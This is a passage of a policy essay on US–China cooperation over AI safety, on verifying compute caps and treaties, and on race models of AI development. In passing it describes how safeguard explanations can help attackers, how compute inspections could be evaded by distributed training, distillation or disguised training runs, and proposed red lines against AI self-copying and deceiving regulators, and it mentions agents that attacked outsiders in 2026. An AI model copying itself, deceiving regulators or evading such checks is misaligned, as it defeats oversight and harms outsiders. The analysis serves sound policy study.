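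Contact between engineers is very uneven. American companies hire from one another constantly, so tacit knowledge moves between them whether or not they cooperate. Academics have the closest links between the United States and China. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most such papers have no foreign co-author. The governments have done much less. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists official talks in Geneva in 2024, an agreement that year to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons, and several unofficial meetings. At one of these meetings, scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. None of these contacts resembles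 the Russian exchange, in which the people who built the weapons met regularly for years.

Contact between rivals can also weaken over time. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China in that field, ten years after they jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing. Experts still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026.

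RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the nuclear locks, suggesting that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. It adds that later cooperation may depend on a record of contact between experts. Talks about risk management would not build that record if they involved only diplomats and lawyers. Including a few engineers from the companies' safety teams would help, since they could discuss how to define an incident without discussing how to train a model, and would already know one another if a more urgent problem came up.

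### Exposing one's own weaknesses

A country that explains its nuclear lock to a rival may also reveal how to bypass it. Barez and colleagues describe the same risk in interpretability, where a detailed account of how a model recognises dangerous requests can help someone with access to the model get around the safeguard. If several companies' models share a design, the account may help someone bypass the safeguards on all of them, since attacks written for one model often work on others.

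Security engineers address this problem by designing systems that stay secure after publication. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard and to attack one another's proposals in public. A Belgian design won in 2000, and banks and governments worldwide now use it. An attacker who knows the whole method but not the secret key still can't read the message. AI safeguards have not reached this standard. Barez and colleagues recommend testing each one against attackers who know exactly how it works, and a company whose safeguard passed such a test could explain it to a rival with little worry.

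For the others, timing matters. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing. A company could do the same with a flaw in a shared design by fixing its own models first and then telling its rivals how to fix theirs. The rivals would be exposed for a while, but not for as long as if they had never heard of the flaw.

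Disclosing weaknesses so that developers can fix them works badly for open-weight models. A company that sells access to a closed model can replace it quickly, but thousands of people may keep using their own copies of an open one. Published weaknesses therefore do more lasting harm to Chinese developers, who release most of their strong models with open weights, than to OpenAI or Anthropic. However, open weights also let researchers anywhere study a model's internals and propose a fix without asking permission. A Chinese developer also gives away few secrets by discussing a design it has already published, while an American company would be revealing details it has kept private.

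Rivals that share a design have more reason to fear exposing weaknesses, but they also have more to gain from discussing them. If their systems were entirely different, a company could describe a weakness in its rival's system without harming itself, but it would rarely be able to find one or know how to fix it.

### Four areas of cooperation between states

Bucknall and colleagues consider the same problem for governments, with the United States and China as their main example. They identify four risks of cooperating on AI safety research. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, and it could help a rival catch up or pull ahead. It could also expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in jointly written software.

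Bucknall and colleagues then judge how far these risks apply to four kinds of work. They consider research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, fairly low-risk because it mostly confirms things that both sides already know. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used wouldn't make any model more capable. The methods can also limit what an inspector sees, much as the Open Skies Treaty lets countries photograph each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that one side hides a flaw in the checking method that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

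Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident, are also relatively easy to agree on, because they mostly contain what everyone in the field knows and reaching agreement doesn't require access to anyone's systems. Governments and companies may still try to write standards that favour their own industries.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster for joint safety experiments could also train a more dangerous model, and a participant could tamper with software that everybody runs. Some infrastructure avoids these problems, including the general testing software that AISI and a Singaporean foundation have published.

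Sharing evaluations of dangerous abilities can be risky. A good evaluation has to bring out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing that can make the model more useful in general. Asking models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers in tests, and some developers later built it into their products. A precise test also gives anyone trying to develop a dangerous ability a way to measure their progress. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may reveal what a government considers most dangerous, and joint testing can require privileged access to the models. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

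The assessment is based on the judgement of 22 experts, who don't claim to have measured anything. They leave the benefits of each area for others to study, which limits what a government can conclude from the ranking. Protocols are low-risk partly because they transfer so little, and a shared definition of an incident won't prevent an attack by an agent. Cooperation so far doesn't closely match the ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 despite competing directly, and the American and British governments have run joint evaluations since 2024. Companies in the same country have trade secrets to protect from each other but fewer national secrets, and allies trust each other more, so the ranking probably applies best to the United States and China.

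A shared design affects the four risks differently. It makes verification methods and protocols easier to write, because both sides train on similar chips and mean similar things by "a training run". But it also makes a rival more likely to be able to use a technique for drawing out a model's abilities immediately. So among countries that build similar systems, the gap between the areas where cooperation is easier and those where it is harder is probably wider.

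### Safety methods that also raise capability

One objection to sharing safety methods is that many of them make AI more capable as well. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

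$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%. Developers then train the main model to write high-scoring answers.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, largely out of concern for safety, because it let people teach a system goals that they couldn't write down as a formula. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, the model gave false and offensive answers less often. It also became much more useful, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. A government that had shared the method with a rival purely as a safety measure would also have handed over one of the main ingredients of a commercial chatbot.

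Sharing safety research can also help a rival build stronger models indirectly. As Bucknall and colleagues note, safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment. A company won't sell an agent to handle customers' data if it can't trust the agent with that data, however capable the agent is. If a rival's safety team shows the company how to make the agent dependable, the company can sell it and use the money to train a stronger model.

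The objection is strongest against methods that change how a model behaves, which are also the hardest to teach on Ding's scale. It is much weaker against sandboxes, alarms and searches for past incidents, because these don't make a model more capable. A method or test can't be sorted into either group by its name alone. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a method can appear to improve safety when it has mostly made the model more capable overall. Before sharing a method, a company could try it on a small model and measure its effects on both safety and capability. The company would have a good case for sharing the method if it greatly reduced harmful actions and left scores in programming and science unchanged.

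Keeping methods secret has a drawback too, since it would delay rivals' use of them, especially those that only prevent harm to outsiders. Rivals with the same paradigm are likely to find a profitable method on their own before long, because they see similar problems and have the same commercial reasons to solve them. They have less reason to look for a method that only protects outsiders.

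## How verifiable agreements depend on a common technology

Governments can require companies to protect outsiders even when it isn't profitable. But a government that restrains its own companies will want evidence that a rival government is doing the same. The United States and China don't trust each other's assurances on this, so an agreement between them has to limit something both can count.

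The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile launchers, because satellites could count silos. It didn't limit warheads per missile, which satellites couldn't see. Both countries then fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each, so even an accurate count of launchers became a poorer measure of the danger.

Satellites cannot photograph a model's dangerous abilities, but under the present paradigm, training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large data centres and use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can count the chips, measure the power and estimate how much training they allow. But if Chinese companies could get the same abilities from a tenth of the chips, the same chip limit for both countries would hold back only the Americans.

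### Counting a training run

A simple rule gives the compute for the main training run of a language model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active per token and D is the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

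$$6 \times (100 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{12}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in five weeks, and would draw roughly 14 megawatts with their cooling. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the training compute without seeing the model.

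The example is just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Other legislators have chosen a line ten times as high.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | publish safety information, report critical incidents; more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
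| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | similar to California's |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with other conditions | identify and reduce risks, monitor incidents |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute went into them. These rules therefore contain no compute threshold that a treaty between China and its main rival could build on.

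The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already misses some large models. By the same rule, the main training run comes to about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5 and 6.6 × 10²⁴ for Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three are below the threshold, at least before adding the compute for reinforcement learning. These laws also rely on developers to report their own totals, which is reasonable in a country with courts and auditors but wouldn't satisfy a rival state.

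### What would break the count

Compute used after the main training run already complicates agreements that limit training. Developers now put large amounts of it into reinforcement learning, and since OpenAI released o1 in 2024 they have also let models reason for longer before they answer. A threshold on training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, however much that adds to what it can do. A limit on chips is more robust because training and use both need them, but inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart, since a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time writing answers, as it does when serving customers. Newsit's *Η μάχη ΗΠΑ και Κίνας για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη απειλεί την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a Greek report of an article in The Economist, gives the extreme case, in which a system training to become superintelligent passes for a chatbot answering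 everyday questions.

Better algorithms matter little over a few months and a great deal over several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, an ability that takes C today would take

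$$C_t = \frac{C}{3^{t}}$$

At that rate, what takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²² in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover smaller and more numerous clusters of chips. But someone with few chips may be able to do less than the trend implies, because some of the most important improvements have different effects at small and large scale.

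Companies already spread single training runs over several of their own data centres. This hardly affects the count, because each site is large enough to find. Hundreds of small sites connected over the internet would be much harder to find, but so far developers have trained only small models this way. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or one two-hundredth of the example above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the method's growing success weakens inspections for hidden clusters. Whistleblowers could still reveal such a project, as could chain-of-custody records, which track each chip from factory to owner.

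Different chips complicate the count but don't prevent it. The parties can convert every chip into "H100-equivalents", provided they agree on the number format, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Tracking new chips is harder when there are two supply chains. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors in AI chips, so inspectors could start there, but China is building up its own production. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because the country was developing competitors.

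A design that needed very little compute would damage verification most, because inspectors could then infer almost nothing about a programme's abilities from its number of chips. No alternative to the dominant paradigm has publicly reached the frontier with so little compute. Distillation already has some of this effect, because a model trained with little compute can learn from one that took much more. On 8 September 2026, Newsit reports, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese AI laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors. If the accusation is true, part of the compute behind some Chinese models was used in American data centres, and inspectors who counted only China's chips would miss it.

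### Tools made for one kind of chip

Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters whatever the hardware, but the tools that show what the chips are doing depend heavily on the type of chip. For example, recent Nvidia chips can use a secret key from the factory to sign a statement about the software that controls them. To check it, an inspector needs Nvidia's software and has to trust Nvidia. Huawei's chips have different control software and different keys, so someone would have to design and test a separate system for them. Tools that recognise training from patterns in power use or network traffic would also need new measurements for each type of chip.

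Another proposed check is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and the inspector reruns the training from one saved version to see if it produces the next. But computers round numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, which can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Over trillions of operations, even an honest developer's results won't match exactly on another company's chips. The inspector has to either allow a margin of error, which a cheat might exploit, or keep a stock of the kind of chips the developer used.

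Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust checks built into the other's hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. If both countries used the same chips, the same inspection tools would work in both, but a flaw in those tools would undermine every inspection.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification aren't feasible yet, but that inspections of data centres can often take their place. Inspectors can seal a cabinet or watch a loading bay without knowing who made the chips. Inspections are politically difficult, however, because a government has to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

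### What the verification studies assume

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. If one fails, another may still detect a violation. But the study covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips, and many of the devices it describes don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

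*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect only the largest computing clusters, helped by a unique identity number on each chip. The paper also notes that inspections have often met resistance. Soviet leaders long refused them, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

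MIRI's proposal is the most demanding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out in full treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They would begin with on-site inspectors because secure monitoring built into chips might take two to five years to develop.

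All of these proposals for monitoring chips assume that dangerous AI will continue to need many chips. Checks that rely on people depend much less on this assumption. A researcher who knows about a secret project and has a safe way to report it can do so even if the project runs on an entirely new kind of computer.

### MIRI's limits on research

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft proposal for a worldwide limit on training compute. MIRI's later version adds controls on research because its drafters don't believe a compute cap would last without them.

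Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Existing models could keep running, but developers couldn't train a new one like the example above, which takes twelve times the permitted compute.

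The research rules would prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as new ways of training a model across many sites. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized training runs that remain legal used only approved methods, for instance those on a list. They would treat a novel method as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

The case for these limits is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then produce it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of ordinary progress. They also think a paradigm other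 than deep learning would probably need much less compute, so their agreement would fail if one succeeded, unless it restricted that research as well.

The limits would be very hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, from rewards for whistleblowers to auditors who work inside AI companies full time, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. But about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and no known method could find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and developers need them because many ideas that work in a small test fail at scale.

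People may therefore be easier to monitor than chips. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, and that a legal ban would reduce their combined effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the estimate of the ban's effect speculative. Monitoring researchers becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because anyone can copy a capable system and run it out of inspectors' sight.

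Another objection concerns freedom and the abuse of power. The 28 mechanisms include monitoring software on employees' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher accepts that some of the mechanisms might be undesirable. An agreement would also have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science, and officials could use a vague definition to suppress work they disliked.

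The limits would also keep developers on the present paradigm. MIRI's proposal describes deep learning as opaque and "highly prone" to producing AI that isn't aligned with human interests, yet it would let developers continue using existing deep learning models while blocking most attempts to develop a better paradigm. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, would need a new training method, and a guardrail as capable as today's agents would probably need more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would preserve any flaw that existing models share. MIRI would answer that stopping everyone at today's level is still safer than letting them all go further, and its proposal allows for a jointly monitored project once alignment research has matured.

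Whether an agreement needs to control research depends largely on how long it has to last. I think MIRI is right that a cap meant to last for decades needs some control. For a three-year agreement, governments could instead lower the threshold by a factor of three each year, which would offset the average trend but not a sudden jump. They could also test finished models and investigate any that were far more capable than their declared compute would suggest. Researchers could then register a new method for review instead of abandoning it. This would leave more room for a safer design, but also for a dangerous one.

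### Transparency and security

Political scientists have studied why states so seldom agree to limit arms. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. If T stands for the amount of transparency, an agreement is possible only when

$$T_{\text{needed to detect cheating}} \leq T_{\text{the inspected state can safely allow}}$$

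One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who could search anywhere for weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself, which would help an enemy attack it. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct them even where it had no weapons to hide.

Similarity between rival AI programmes reduces both how much inspectors need to see and how much each country can safely show them. An American inspector who knows what a training run normally looks like needs to see less of a Chinese one to recognise it. But, as with shared safety methods, each country's companies could immediately use whatever its inspectors learned. The closed American companies would have more to lose from this than DeepSeek.

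Inspectors can count chips without learning anything about how a company trains its models, but to check limits on research they have to look at code and experiments. This favours limits that inspectors can check by counting. For limits on research, Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reads the code and reports only violations, but both governments would have to trust it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) that agreement is least likely when a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology has spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then need more access to tell the uses apart, and that access exposes more secrets. General-purpose AI meets both conditions, since the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, perhaps in the same data centre.

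A shared paradigm lets rivals draw a measurable line between large and small training runs, but it doesn't make military and civilian uses any easier to distinguish. A compute cap therefore restricts hospitals and laboratories along with armies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to general AI and instead proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that such a cartel would need very intrusive inspections.

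Some American analysts think any treaty would bind only their own side. An article published by NIPP, an American defence think-tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. This argument is weaker against an agreement that lets each country check the other than against one that relies on promises, unless the checks are too weak to catch a large secret project.

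### What the United States and China have agreed

Official cooperation is still far from an agreement that would require inspectors. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at the 2024 talks in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November, both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public.

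In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange by November, while the Chinese statement calls them an "AI Dialogue" and puts the exchange in November. A binding treaty would have to define "SI". It is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so one official could take it to mean chatbots and another a machine far beyond human ability.

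InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't settle when the incident channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the governments would tell each other. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about how the channel would be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a report when an agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly qualify under Triolo's test but perhaps not under Chan's. Triolo added that each government would have to require its own companies to report incidents before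 it could pass them on.

In November Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is promising because laboratories in both countries have already tested each other's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the incident channel was still in development on 12 November. Neither government appears to have said by the end of the month whether the exchange had taken place.

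After Trump and Xi met again in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Counting chips or measuring compute would not reveal the change.

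The other official forum is the international network of AI institutes, which the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and seven other members launched in November 2024. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, which could eventually provide technical standards for a treaty. But China was not a founding member, and the network has no power to carry out inspections. Neither the network nor the US–China dialogue yet verifies any limit on AI.

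### Acting alike without a treaty

Rivals may not always need an agreement. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) quotes Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, on what could happen if the two countries write their rules in parallel. He says both may respond sensibly if they "read the same technical papers and have a similar ground truth". A shared paradigm helps because a paper about one country's models then contains evidence about the other's.

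Channels for technical cooperation already exist. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance grew while cooperation on policy broke down. It mentions a bilateral glossary of AI terms from Brookings and Tsinghua University, and regular meetings of scientists on AI safety. Such contacts don't require either government to admit inspectors or believe the other's promises.

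Parallel action works best for measures that are worthwhile whatever the rival does. A Chinese company that read about the Hugging Face attack would benefit from sealing its own test environments even if no American company did. By contrast, a country that limits training gives up an advantage, and most of the benefit comes only if its rival stops too. Both governments can read the same papers and conclude that a limit would be wise, but neither can learn from those papers whether the other is observing it.

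As a middle course, the two countries could agree on common safety tests but keep their results private. Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks, told The Economist that it is hard to separate data for monitoring safety from information that helps to develop AI. Withholding the results would ease that worry, but each side would have to guess how the other had scored. A company that found a dangerous ability in its own model would still learn something useful.

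So far the evidence that shared reading leads to similar conduct is mixed. Chinese state media were sceptical of Mythos at first but came to take it seriously, and the alarm in both capitals helped restart the talks. However, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* also reports that the documents published with DeepSeek's V4 model left out safeguards that are common at American companies. DeepSeek's engineers know the American research well enough to build on its training methods. They may have had too little time or money for the safety work, or considered their models too weak to need it.

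## How technical similarity changes the incentive to race

A company or country can spend more time on safety work if it is confident that no rival will overtake it in the meantime. A shared paradigm weakens that confidence in two ways. Rivals can copy each other quickly, as Zhipu did when it adopted DeepSeek's attention design, and this shortens the leader's advantage. They can also see how short that advantage is, because they run the same benchmarks and know roughly what performance to expect from a given amount of training compute.

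Similarity doesn't necessarily make a race more dangerous. A programme that can see its rival is far ahead may give up, and then neither has a reason to hurry. Formal models of races help separate these effects.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

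A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its safety, so cutting corners rarely decides the race when μ is large but often does when μ is small. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own level. The results depend on what the teams know. The table gives the formulas for n teams, then the results for two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1.

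| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | $\mu/(en)$ | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | $x/(en-e+1)$ | 25% | 33% |
| Everybody's | $\Delta/e$ | 70% | 42% |

The last formula, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, matters most here. To win, the follower has to set its safety below s − Δ, so a win is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to challenge as long as

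$$s - \Delta \leq (1-e)\,s, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If copying halves the lead, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 85%.

Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce risk. If the two capabilities are 1.8 and 0.7, a leader who can see the gap chooses full safety, but one who knows only its own capability chooses 0.9 and leaves a 10% risk. At maximum enmity, the added risk from knowing more in close races outweighs this benefit. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5 it doesn't, and the average risk is 42% when teams know everyone's capability and 56% when they know only their own. In this model, risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know more, but no real programme can choose to know so little.

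More competitors make the top two likelier to be close. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the last row becomes 67%.

### When information lowers the danger

In this model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If state i has a net performance of k, its capability minus its safety, it beats state j with probability

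$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

The parameter m measures the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness (m) also determines whether knowing a rival's capabilities reduces risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, states that know each other's capabilities face more risk than states that know only their own when m is above about 6, and less when it is below. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so close rivals gain little from cutting corners, and the benefit of recognising a large gap outweighs the added risk from learning that the race is close.

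The historical cases fit the theory only loosely. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected hundreds of them by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Because capabilities were hidden, the side that was ahead had believed it was far behind. But even after learning this, the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance can't explain the whole buildup.

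### How quickly AI rivals copy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. The lag in hacking or biology, where it matters more for safety, could be longer or shorter than these overall figures.

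Companies dispute how much of this speed comes from distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. If the accusation is right, some followers depend on the leader's outputs. Blocking the accounts would then lengthen the lag, and a company that mostly distils would struggle to get ahead, a limit that doesn't apply to copying from published research.

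### What the race models leave out

Both models treat the value of winning as fixed. In reality, quick copying shortens the lead and also makes winning less valuable, because a rival has the same thing four months later. This should make companies less willing to take risks to be first. The main reason to doubt that is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. If a company with such a system could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, winning would be extremely valuable. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but a company that believes it is has the same incentive to hurry either way.

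The assumption that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster fits recent events badly. Several companies' agents attacked outsiders in 2026, and the attacks did not depend on any of those companies winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this case and find more danger, because each side's caution gives less protection when the other side can also cause a disaster. With enmity at 0.9 and both sides contributing equally to the risk, each chooses only 55% as much safety as in the basic version where nobody knows anyone's capability.

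Real companies also make their choices repeatedly and can respond to each other, so they can reach agreements that a single-round model rules out. And some safety work barely slows a company down. Sealing a test environment takes little time, whereas delaying a training run causes the kind of delay that the models describe.

A bigger lead isn't always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* in which a wider gap lowers risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones, where the laggard may gamble on untested technology. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Rivals that copy each other within months may be too close for such a bargain.

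### A thin lead in company policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. The February 2026 version limits that promise to cases where Anthropic has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic can continue if it no longer believes it has the lead. The argument is that a careful company that stops alone leaves frontier development to less careful ones.

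This company policy is close to the formula Δ/e. With American rivals at most a few months behind, the condition will rarely hold, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does. The policy also makes Anthropic's caution depend directly on a competitor's speed, and a shared paradigm should strengthen that dependence.

Yet in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research continued and would recover part of the lost time. Even so, the delay is evidence against the strictest reading of the race models, in which a company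 this close to its rivals would never give up the time.

### Would different designs calm the race?

If rivals built their systems on different principles, each would find the other's work harder to copy and its progress harder to judge. A leader could expect to keep its lead for longer and might use some of it to work on safety, but it might not know that it was ahead.

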